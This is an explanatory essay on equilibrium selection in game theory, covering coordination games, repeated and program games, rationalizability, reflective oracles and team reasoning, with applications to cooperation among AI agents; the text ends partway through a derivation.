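# Equilibrium Selection and Cooperation Among Reasoning Agents

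## Games with more than one equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoffs represent everything a player cares about, so they already include any concern for how other players fare.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Around 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one, provided that players may randomise. Many games have several. Equilibrium selection is the question of which one the players will or should reach. It matters because a strategy that does well in one equilibrium may do badly against a strategy from another. Two competent players can choose strategies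 from different equilibria and end up with an outcome neither wanted, which game theorists call miscoordination.

### Hi-Lo

For two players, theorists write the payoffs in a matrix. One player, Row, picks a row while the other, Column, picks a column, without knowing the other's choice. The cell where the choices meet gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. The simplest game with a selection problem worth the name is Hi-Lo, here with the payoffs that Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, give it:

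| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching alone. If both play High, each gets 2, and a player who switched alone would get 0, so this is an equilibrium. Both playing Low is also an equilibrium, because each gets 1 and a player who switched alone would get 0. In the other two cells, where the players fail to coordinate, both get 0 and either would gain by switching.

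A third equilibrium appears once players randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose Column plays High with probability p. Row then expects 2p from High and 1 − p from Low. Row should choose whichever is larger, so Row is willing to randomise only when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The same reasoning applies to Column, so in the mixed equilibrium both play High with probability 1/3. The better option gets the lower probability because each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent. The players mismatch four times in nine and expect 2/3 each, less than if they had settled on Low.

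An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. In Hi-Lo, both-High is efficient and both-Low is not. Both-Low is still an equilibrium because an equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by switching alone, and switching from Low to High helps only if both players do it.

### Four more games

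The **Stag Hunt** goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each could catch a hare alone. These payoffs are Robert Aumann's, as Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report them:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 9 for hunting stag and 8 for hunting hare. If the partner hunts hare, the hunter gets 0 for stag and 7 for hare. A lone hare hunter does slightly better than two, perhaps because two might chase the same hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but only the first is efficient. If the hunters miscoordinate, the stag hunter gets 0 while the hare hunter still gets 8. There is again a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability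 7/8. A hunter who is less than 7/8 sure that the other will hunt stag does better hunting hare. Theorists call the safer equilibrium, in which both hunt hare, risk dominant.

People sometimes miscoordinate in games like this. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had volunteers at the University of Manchester play two close variants of the Stag Hunt for money, over ten rounds with a new partner each time. When the players could not communicate, one chose the risky action and the other the safe one in 30% of plays in one variant and 27% in the other, so those plays did not end in a pure equilibrium.

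**Chicken** is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other. The payoffs come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, who add a further action for one player that does not matter here:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The best reply to Dare is Swerve and vice versa, so exactly one player swerves in each of the two pure equilibria. If both swerve, they get 3 each, which is efficient but not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by daring instead. If each player aims for the equilibrium it prefers, both dare and get -9 each.

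The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) uses the same example of two countries that dispute territory and must decide whether to mobilise. The Academy finds the mixed equilibrium the more plausible prediction if the countries have no shared principle for deciding who backs down. With the numbers above, each side dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of 8/3, and they crash once in 36 times on average.

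The **Scheduling Game** comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). Two people have their AI assistants arrange a meeting, and they meet only if the assistants propose the same time slot.

| | Column names slot 1 | Column names slot 2 | Column names slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row names slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
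| Row names slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row names slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any slot is an equilibrium if both assistants name it. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient, but slot 3 is not, since moving from it to slot 1 helps Row without hurting Column. There are also four mixed equilibria, for a total of seven. In the worst of them, both assistants randomize over all three slots, and each has an expected payoff of only 3/7.

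The assistants can fail to meet even if each has only a little optimism that the other will give way. Suppose Row's assistant expects Column's assistant to name slot 1 or slot 2. Holding out for slot 1 is the better bet if the chance that Column's assistant names it too exceeds one in four. Column's assistant can reason the same way about slot 2. Each then acts sensibly on its own beliefs, but they name different slots and don't meet.

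The **Prisoner's Dilemma** is the odd one out. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, uses these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. The player gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, so two players who meet once have no selection problem. Their difficulty is that this equilibrium is the only inefficient outcome of the four.

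### Three kinds of multiplicity

Having several equilibria can mean quite different things, and a remedy for one case may be useless in another.

Sometimes the equilibria differ only in name. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but it makes no difference which. The economist Thomas Schelling asked pairs of people to each write down a positive whole number, with a prize if the numbers matched. That game has an equilibrium for every positive whole number, all equally good. None of the five games above is purely of this kind, though Hi-Lo would be if Low also had a payoff of 2. Communication solves the problem completely, since one player can announce a choice and the other has every reason to follow. Without communication, the players need a shared convention.

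Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, built a small demonstration of what happens when agents follow different conventions. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When put on the same road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often deployed systems would clash, and the model is several generations old. But the failures came from the conflicting conventions rather than a lack of skill, and a more capable driver with the same training would have pulled to the same side.

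In Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, all players prefer the same equilibrium. Nearly everyone chooses High in Hi-Lo, as Gold and Colman note, but it is difficult to explain why in theory, because High is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it too. The Stag Hunt adds a practical difficulty, because a hunter who agrees that the stag is best may still go for the hare if the other hunter might not turn up.

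Chicken and the Scheduling Game are harder because they are bargaining problems, in which both players gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. Talking helps much less than it does in choosing a side of the road, since each player can announce its preferred equilibrium and wait for the other to give in. Even an apparently fair compromise can fail. In Chicken, an agreement to toss a coin for who swerves is worth 3 to each player in expectation. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 without the agreement, so neither will see the coin toss as an improvement. Both players can hold this expectation, even though they can't both be right. A player who doesn't hold it also has a reason to profess it, to press the other to swerve.

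Researchers also differ on whether "miscoordination" requires a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues use the word only for agents that share a goal, and call failures between agents with different goals "conflict". DiGiovanni and colleagues also apply it to bargaining problems. This wider sense is more useful for equilibrium selection because the mechanism is the same whether or not the agents share a goal.

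### Repetition adds equilibria

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium when the players meet once. If they meet again and again without end, it has infinitely many.

This follows from the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof. Aumann proved a general version in 1959. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the player can guarantee whatever the others do. The theorem states that if players care about their average payoff over endless rounds, some Nash equilibrium yields any combination of averages that the game can produce and that is individually rational for each player. In the proof, the players follow a pattern that yields the desired averages, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the guaranteed minimum from then on. Nobody departs, because a departure gains something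 for one round and loses in all later ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can guarantee 2 by always defecting, so any feasible pair of average payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium as long as neither is below 2. Players can sustain full cooperation with grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the version in which players discount the future, so that a payoff t rounds away counts for γ^t of its value, with γ below 1. Cooperating forever is then worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now and being punished afterwards is worth 5 + 2γ/(1 − γ). Grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation even when players have limited patience, as long as γ is at least 2/3.

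Repetition makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, but it also allows many other equilibria. Mutual defection in every round is still one. In another, Row always cooperates and Column defects every fourth round, with permanent defection as the penalty for any other departure from cooperation. Row then averages 2.25 per round and Column 3.5. Row has reason to accept this because permanent defection would bring only 2 per round. Column could defect as often as every third round before Row's average fell to 2, leaving Row with nothing to lose by defecting.

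Suppose Row plays grim trigger, expecting full cooperation, while Column plays the lopsided pattern. Both cooperate for three rounds. In the fourth, Column defects as its pattern prescribes, and Row takes this as a betrayal and defects permanently. Column sees Row's defection as a breach, so it defects permanently too. Both average 2 from then on, even though each was following a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium worth more than 2 to both of them. Repetition has created a serious selection problem in a game that had none when played once, and the players rank some of the equilibria differently.

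### Agents from different developers

In chess and other two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other, so a developer training a program to play them can ignore the selection problem. Most dealings between AI agents will not be so purely competitive. The agents will buy and sell, share roads and arrange meetings for people whose interests partly overlap, and their developers may never have agreed on a convention. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that learning algorithms are often guaranteed to reach some equilibrium but not a good one, and that standard algorithms have tended to learn mutual defection in experiments on repeated games. They also warn of a subtler failure, in which each agent plays its part in a different equilibrium that slightly favours its own side, and the resulting combination is not an equilibrium and does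 little good for anyone. Letting agents read each other's code, as in program games, makes new cooperative equilibria possible, but the agents still have to settle on one.

Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an equilibrium, and the rules give different answers in these games. Agents who aim for the equilibrium that is best for everyone hunt the stag, while agents who aim for the safest one hunt the hare. Neither rule decides between slot 1 and slot 2. A rule of choosing whatever stands out might settle it, if the same thing stands out to both assistants. A rule of fair division, which could recommend tossing a coin between the two slots, might also work if both assistants have the same idea of what is fair. Some theorists hold that rationality alone favours no equilibrium over another and that any such rule has to come from somewhere else. A more recent proposal is to leave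 the choice open and reduce the harm when agents fail to coordinate. The two assistants could first agree that the meeting takes place at slot 3 if their demands clash, and then each go on demanding their favourite slot.

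## The view that rationality alone does not choose

Some theorists hold that none of these rules follows from rationality. In their view, a rational player forms beliefs about what the others will do and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that other agents' acts are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". If one reasonable set of beliefs leads to both-High in Hi-Lo and another leads to both-Low, rationality on this view does not settle which to choose.

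But unlike the weather, other players are rational, and each player may know this about the others. So it matters how much that knowledge narrows what a player can reasonably believe.

### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out the answer. Both start by assuming that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bernheim also assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge.

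A rational player uses only strategies that are best replies to some belief about the other player, so all other strategies can be eliminated. Each player knows that the other reasons this way, so neither can expect the other to use an eliminated strategy. This may rule out further strategies that were best replies only to the eliminated ones. The process repeats until no more strategies can be eliminated. The strategies that survive are rationalizable, which means that a player can defend each of them with a consistent chain of beliefs about what the other will do, what the other expects, and so on.

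Repeatedly ruling out choices that are never best can settle a game completely. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. Each agent's payoff is the lower of the two levels, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if both chose the same. Level 7 is never the best choice. Level 6 gives a higher payoff than 7 if the other agent chooses 6 or 7 and the same payoff otherwise, and an agent sure that the other will go below 6 does better by choosing a level below 6 itself. Once 7 is ruled out, the same reasoning rules out 6, then 5, and so on until only 0 remains. Both agents end up with 2, when they could have had 9 each at level 7.

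In Hi-Lo, by contrast, the process removes nothing. High is a best reply for a player who thinks the other player is at least 1/3 likely to play High. Otherwise, the best reply is Low. Row could defend playing Low by saying, "I expect Column to play Low. That's rational for Column, who expects me to play Low. Column has good reason to expect that, because Column thinks I expect Column to play Low." Row can extend this reasoning forever without attributing an irrational choice to anyone.

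Row could justify High with a similar chain of reasoning. So Row might play High while Column plays Low, each for sound reasons, and both would get 0. Pearce notes that, in general, a combination of rationalizable strategies need not be a Nash equilibrium. Bernheim notes that every strategy in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, so removing strategies that are not rationalizable can never eliminate one equilibrium in favour of another. It removes nothing in the Stag Hunt, Chicken or the Scheduling Game either.

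The sceptic agrees that both players in Hi-Lo can see that both-High is better for both, but doesn't accept that this makes Low a silly choice. The players' agreement about which equilibrium is better gives neither of them a belief about what the other will do, unless they also assume that people act on such agreements. People may well do so, but Bernheim would class that assumption as psychology. In his view, even a technique that always isolated a single equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, and it would predict behaviour only if players already found that equilibrium salient.

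Bernheim takes the same view of communication before the game. If the players agree on an equilibrium but can't enforce the agreement, one might still depart from it, expecting the other to depart too and to expect the same in return. He thinks this is improbable but not irrational.

### What players must know to reach an equilibrium

If common knowledge of rationality isn't enough for Nash equilibrium, something else is needed. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the weakest conditions that would be sufficient.

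They begin with an easy case. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, because everyone is making a best reply to what the others do. Their example has the payoffs of Hi-Lo, and in the situation they discuss, both players choose Low, each knowing that the other will.

Players usually don't know each other's choices and have only expectations about them. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that if each of two players knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what probabilities the other assigns to their actions, then those probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

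In Hi-Lo, for example, let p be the probability Row assigns to Column playing High, and q the probability Column assigns to Row playing High.

- If p is strictly between 0 and 1, Row thinks Column might do either. Row knows that Column is rational and knows q, so both actions must be best replies to q, which requires q = 1/3. The same argument from Column's side then gives p = 1/3.
- If p = 1, Row will play High. Column knows this, so q = 1.
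- If p = 0, Row will play Low, and q = 0.

These are the three equilibria of Hi-Lo, and the theorem applies equally to all of them. When p and q are both 1/3, the players can even choose different options, because their expectations are in equilibrium but not necessarily their actions.

With three or more players the conditions are stricter, partly because two players may hold different expectations about a third. The expectations must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Aumann and Brandenburger give counterexamples to show that weaker conditions are not enough. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

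The important point for equilibrium selection is that the theorem assumes the players already know each other's expectations, and that those expectations already point to one equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how this might happen with a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain. In that example, past bargains determine which equilibrium is selected, and a different history would have led to another. The survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* concludes that arguments of this type are an unsatisfying justification for Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

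### Programs that read each other's code

People can rarely be sure what others expect, but a computer program can read another program's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. The players submit simultaneously, so none of them sees the others' programs before choosing their own. Such games can represent developers designing AI agents and, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), language models, with prompts as the programs.

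Transparency of this kind makes cooperation possible in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching.

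An extra blank line in one of the programs is enough to make both defect. Two developers who both like McAfee's idea could write it out slightly differently and get 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AI systems built for different purposes might need very different code.

Sturdier programs, designed by Barasz and colleagues and by Critch, cooperate if they can prove that the other program cooperates. Two such programs cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove P. The programs find the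 proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles.

A simpler program of Oesterheld's achieves cooperation by simulation. It cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two copies meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, but eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain copies that move. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects averages only 2.03 against it, while cooperating would have brought 3.

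Löbian cooperation requires programs to search for compatible proofs, though their code doesn't have to match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to try to prove. In the Scheduling Game, Löb's theorem implies that two programs will meet at slot 1 if each is written to name slot 1 when it can prove that the other will too. The same construction works equally well for slot 2, so the choice of slot has to come from the programmers.

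Moshe Tennenholtz showed that the range of possibilities is far wider when he proved a folk theorem for program games in 2004. Fortnow (2008) describes the theorem in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* as showing that any individually rational payoffs two players could get from mixed strategies are equilibrium payoffs of the program game, even if they play only once. The proof extends McAfee's trick. Each program checks whether the other is the expected one. If so, it plays its part of the desired outcome, and if not, it holds the other player to the payoff that player can guarantee. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that also covers correlated play, in which the programs can act on a shared coin toss.

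This is the folk theorem for repeated games, except that the threat is in the code instead of in future rounds. The lopsided arrangement from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates with probability 3/4, is also an equilibrium here. In the Scheduling Game, a player can guarantee only 3/7, so the seven equilibria become infinitely many. They include meeting at any of the three slots, a lottery between slots 1 and 2 at a wide range of odds, and many wasteful outcomes in which the assistants often fail to meet. Oesterheld said in an interview with Filan that more opportunities for good equilibria often just mean more equilibria, which typically makes things harder.

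### How transparent programs still fail to meet

DiGiovanni and colleagues show what can go wrong in the Scheduling Game when the assistants can read each other's code. They consider two programs for each player. One is stubborn, and always names its owner's favourite slot. The other is conditional: it gives way if the other program is the stubborn one, and otherwise names its owner's favourite slot. Row's favourite is slot 1 and Column's is slot 2, so the possible results are:

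| | Column's program is stubborn | Column's program is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Row's program is stubborn | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Row's program is conditional | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The conditional program seems sensible to submit, because it takes advantage of programs that give way and avoids a clash with a stubborn one. So Row might well expect Column to submit it, and Row's best reply is the stubborn program, which gets Row 3. If Column reasons the same way, both submit stubborn programs. Both players then get 0, even though each program can read the other perfectly, because neither program uses what it reads.

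The players can end up here without much confidence. Suppose Row thinks that Column will submit either the stubborn program or the conditional one. A program that always names slot 2 is safe for Row, since it gets 1 against either. The stubborn program gets 3 against the conditional program and 0 against the stubborn one, so it has the higher expected payoff if Row thinks the conditional program is more than 1/3 likely. Submitting the conditional program isn't safe either, because two conditional programs also fail to meet. Each detects that the other isn't stubborn and names its own player's preferred slot.

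DiGiovanni and colleagues require only that each program be optimal given its owner's beliefs, so one could object that the players simply have mistaken beliefs. The example would also work under the stronger requirement of rationalizability. The stubborn and conditional programs are best replies to each other, so all four programs are rationalizable. Two players with common knowledge of each other's rationality could therefore still submit the stubborn pair.

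Neither player can learn from the code which program the other will submit in time to choose their own. They therefore have the same selection problem as before, except that they now choose between programs instead of slots. If one player could submit first and let the other see the program, that player would get the better slot, so both have a reason to race to commit. As a remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose having the programs renegotiate after a clash.

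### Agents that predict each other

Perhaps the agents should be able to predict each other as they deliberate, instead of leaving everything to their programmers. But if each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. Mutual prediction can also be inconsistent, as *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs and each could predict the other, whichever was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable.

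Their solution is a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even if the program consults the same oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

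That last clause removes the paradoxes. A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and that is the case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

Fallenstein and colleagues then build agents that use the oracle to find out which of their actions has the higher expected payoff, treating the other agents as an ordinary part of the environment. They prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium and, conversely, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to it.

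In Hi-Lo, the oracle could answer both agents that High is better, and the answer would be correct because both would then play High. An answer of Low would be correct for the same reason. The oracle could also answer "High" a third of the time, which would leave each agent indifferent and so permit the random answers. These are the same three equilibria as before. The agents predict each other as well as possible, but the equilibrium they reach depends on which oracle they share. A proposed refinement, the cooperative oracle, would restrict the choice to oracles with good outcomes, but this adds a selection standard that consistent prediction alone doesn't supply.

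Learning may be a more realistic route to equilibrium, but it still depends on what players expect at the start. Bernheim dismissed the idea that repetition leads to equilibrium, since players who know that they will meet again are playing one larger game, with the same questions about what to expect. Still, players in a long game can learn from what they see. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to predict each other if each starts by giving some positive probability to what the others actually do. This condition, called the "grain of truth", is hard to meet because the best reply to beliefs about a large class of strategies is often too complicated to belong to that class. Two sophisticated players may therefore each have ruled out the other's real strategy from the beginning.

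In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) use reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the class. Players with such beliefs converge on approximate Nash equilibria in repeated games whose rules they know. When they don't know the rules, they still converge if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. The strategies are limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that converge on them, though it can never determine how close it has come.

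This is a substantial result because it gives very general reasoners a consistent way to have beliefs about each other, but it doesn't favour the good equilibria over the bad ones. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about each other, so the selection is again an input. A repeated game also has many equilibria to select from. Two learners who start out nearly certain that the other will always defect may defect forever, with every round confirming what they believed.

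### More to reason from than the payoffs

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They consider someone who must decide whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The right decision depends on which equilibrium of Chicken, if any, the two would reach, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it is natural to be unwilling to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

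They offer this as a judgement and don't try to prove it. The results above support only the narrower claim that payoffs, common knowledge of rationality and even perfect mutual prediction don't single out an equilibrium. Real agents usually have more to go on. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves find it plausible that agents would play two games the same way if the games differ only in action names and payoff scale. This assumption about how agents behave goes beyond individual rationality.

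In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions two other things agents could use to choose an equilibrium. One is convention. When two people in the United States walk towards each other, each is more likely to step to the right because they drive on the right. The other is symmetry. If repetition or an enforcement mechanism makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it seems natural for the players to choose the efficient equilibrium that treats them alike.

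Symmetry is less helpful in the Scheduling Game. Slots 1 and 2 each favour one player, so a rule that treats the players alike can't simply pick one of them. Under such a rule, both assistants can name slot 3, or each can choose at random between slots 1 and 2. Either way each player expects 1, the most a symmetric rule can achieve without a shared coin. That is a lot better than 0, but with a shared coin they could expect 2. Each assistant also has to expect the other to reason from symmetry, which is again a belief that the payoffs don't provide. In games where the players' positions really differ, Oesterheld doesn't see how symmetry would avoid the problem.

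He also thinks that AI systems may be worse placed than people when they meet for the first time without having learned to play against each other. People have had long practice with each other, and conventions that worked badly have probably tended to die out. These AI systems lack that history, and greater capability wouldn't necessarily make up for it, since an agent in a bad equilibrium is already making the best reply to what the others do.

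An economist who only wants to predict what people will do can list the equilibria of a game and say that any of them might happen. Oesterheld points out that a developer can't stop there, because they have to choose how to train the agent.

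## The view that agents should choose the equilibrium best for everyone

The simplest instruction a developer could give an agent is to find the equilibrium that is best for everyone and play its part. Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium, and some player more. In Hi-Lo, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both players to choose High, and in the Stag Hunt it is for both to hunt stag. The rule compares only equilibria, so players who follow it still defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

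### Payoff dominance in Harsanyi and Selten's theory

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built payoff dominance into a theory meant to pick exactly one equilibrium in every finite game. The choice may depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on its history or setting. Van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium* that the theory must therefore give a symmetric game a symmetric solution.

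Their procedure first gives every player a small chance of choosing each action by mistake, which helps rule out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. It then breaks the game into parts that it can solve separately. It deletes any inferior action, meaning one for which some other action is a best reply in all the same situations and more. It compares the candidate equilibria that remain, keeps those that the others dominate least, and repeats this until the list stops shrinking. If more than one is left, it replaces them with a single equilibrium, computed from their average, and starts comparing again.

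The comparisons use both payoff dominance and risk dominance. When the two conflict, as they do in the Stag Hunt, payoff dominance takes priority, so Harsanyi and Selten choose the stag. They didn't derive this priority from anything more basic. They wrote that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential "must explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". An argument of Aumann's about the Stag Hunt later persuaded Harsanyi to give up the principle.

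With more than two players, "best for everyone" can also be ambiguous. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 continue by each choosing A or B. If both choose A, all three players get 2. If both choose B, they get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they choose differently, everyone gets 0. In the payoff-dominant equilibrium, player 3 lets them continue and both choose A. But once player 3 has done so, players 1 and 2 are in a Hi-Lo game, and both do best if they both choose B. If player 3 foresees this and ends the game, all three get 1 instead of 2. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure gives this result because it solves the later part of the game separately.

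People also do not reliably choose as the theory recommends. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a two-player experiment in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, so Harsanyi and Selten's two criteria agreed. Only half of the subjects chose the strategy belonging to that equilibrium.

### Why High is hard to justify

In Hi-Lo, nearly everyone chooses the better equilibrium, and most people would call Low a mistake. But each player has a reason to play High only if the other has one, and neither has one to begin with. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, observe that the players' shared preference for the High outcome does not count as a reason to choose High in the formal theory, though people give it as one.

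Gold and Colman reject an argument for High that starts from ignorance. If Row has no idea what Column will do, Row could give each of Column's options a probability of one half. High is then worth 1 and Low 1/2, so Row plays High. Gold and Colman object that Column can follow this argument too. Column would then be sure that Row will play High, and would play High in response. Row can work this out, and so can't go on believing that Column is equally likely to play either option.

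A defender could reply that one half was only a starting point, and that further thought confirms High. But the starting point needs a justification. A player who started by giving High a probability of one quarter, below the one third needed to justify choosing it, would choose Low, and further thought would confirm Low.

Caring about each other doesn't help the players either. Both get the same payoff in every cell of Hi-Lo, so a player who gives weight to the other's payoff still faces the same numbers. Another approach assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to those players, and so on up the levels. Everyone above the bottom level then plays High. Gold and Colman think this may describe how people behave, but it treats some players as if they didn't reason at all.

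### Team reasoning

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately proposed a different kind of solution, in which players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". A team reasoner works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then does their own part in it. Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument with explicit premises. A member of a group should do their part of a combination of actions if three things are common knowledge in the group:

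- Each member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
- Each member wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible.
- Exactly one combination of actions achieves it best, and this is the combination in question.

In Hi-Lo that combination is both players choosing High, so each should play High. This conclusion isn't conditional on the other player doing the same, so it avoids the circularity of individual reasoning. Individual reasoning is the special case in which the group has one member.

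Gold and Sugden argue that team reasoning changes both the players' goals and the agent who pursues them, and that changing the goals alone, by making the players less selfish, may not be enough. They consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 8 and mutual defection gives each 6, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. Suppose both players care only about the average of the two payoffs but still reason as individuals. Mutual cooperation is then worth 8 to each player, mutual defection 6, and a mismatch 5. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, so the players have the same difficulty as in Hi-Lo.

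With different payoffs, changing the players' goals would be enough to make them cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, the average payoff is 3 if both players cooperate, 2.5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. A player who cares about the average should therefore cooperate whatever the other does. But changing goals in this way doesn't help in Hi-Lo, where the players already want the same thing.

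The economist Ken Binmore objects to any argument for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In his view, payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so he would say that a theorist who finds a player cooperating for the sake of the pair has written down the wrong payoffs. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs describe what each player wants as an individual agent, and that someone who thinks as a member of a pair may want something else. This reply depends on accepting that a pair can be an agent. The case for team reasoning is stronger in Hi-Lo, where neither player has to give anything up.

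### When the other player may not be a team reasoner

Bacharach thought that whether a player sees a game as a problem for "us" is a matter of psychology. He compared it to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. In his view, a game tends to prompt this "we" frame if it has an equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome. Hi-Lo normally prompts it, but the Prisoner's Dilemma does so less reliably because a player may also notice the chance of being double-crossed.

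A player in the "we" frame may therefore be unsure whether the other player is in it too. Let ω be the probability that any given player is, and suppose that a player outside the frame always defects. A team reasoner then compares plans for the pair, knowing that each player will carry out their part only with probability ω. Using the payoffs of 8, 6, 10 and 0 again, the plan that both cooperate gives an expected average payoff of

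8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

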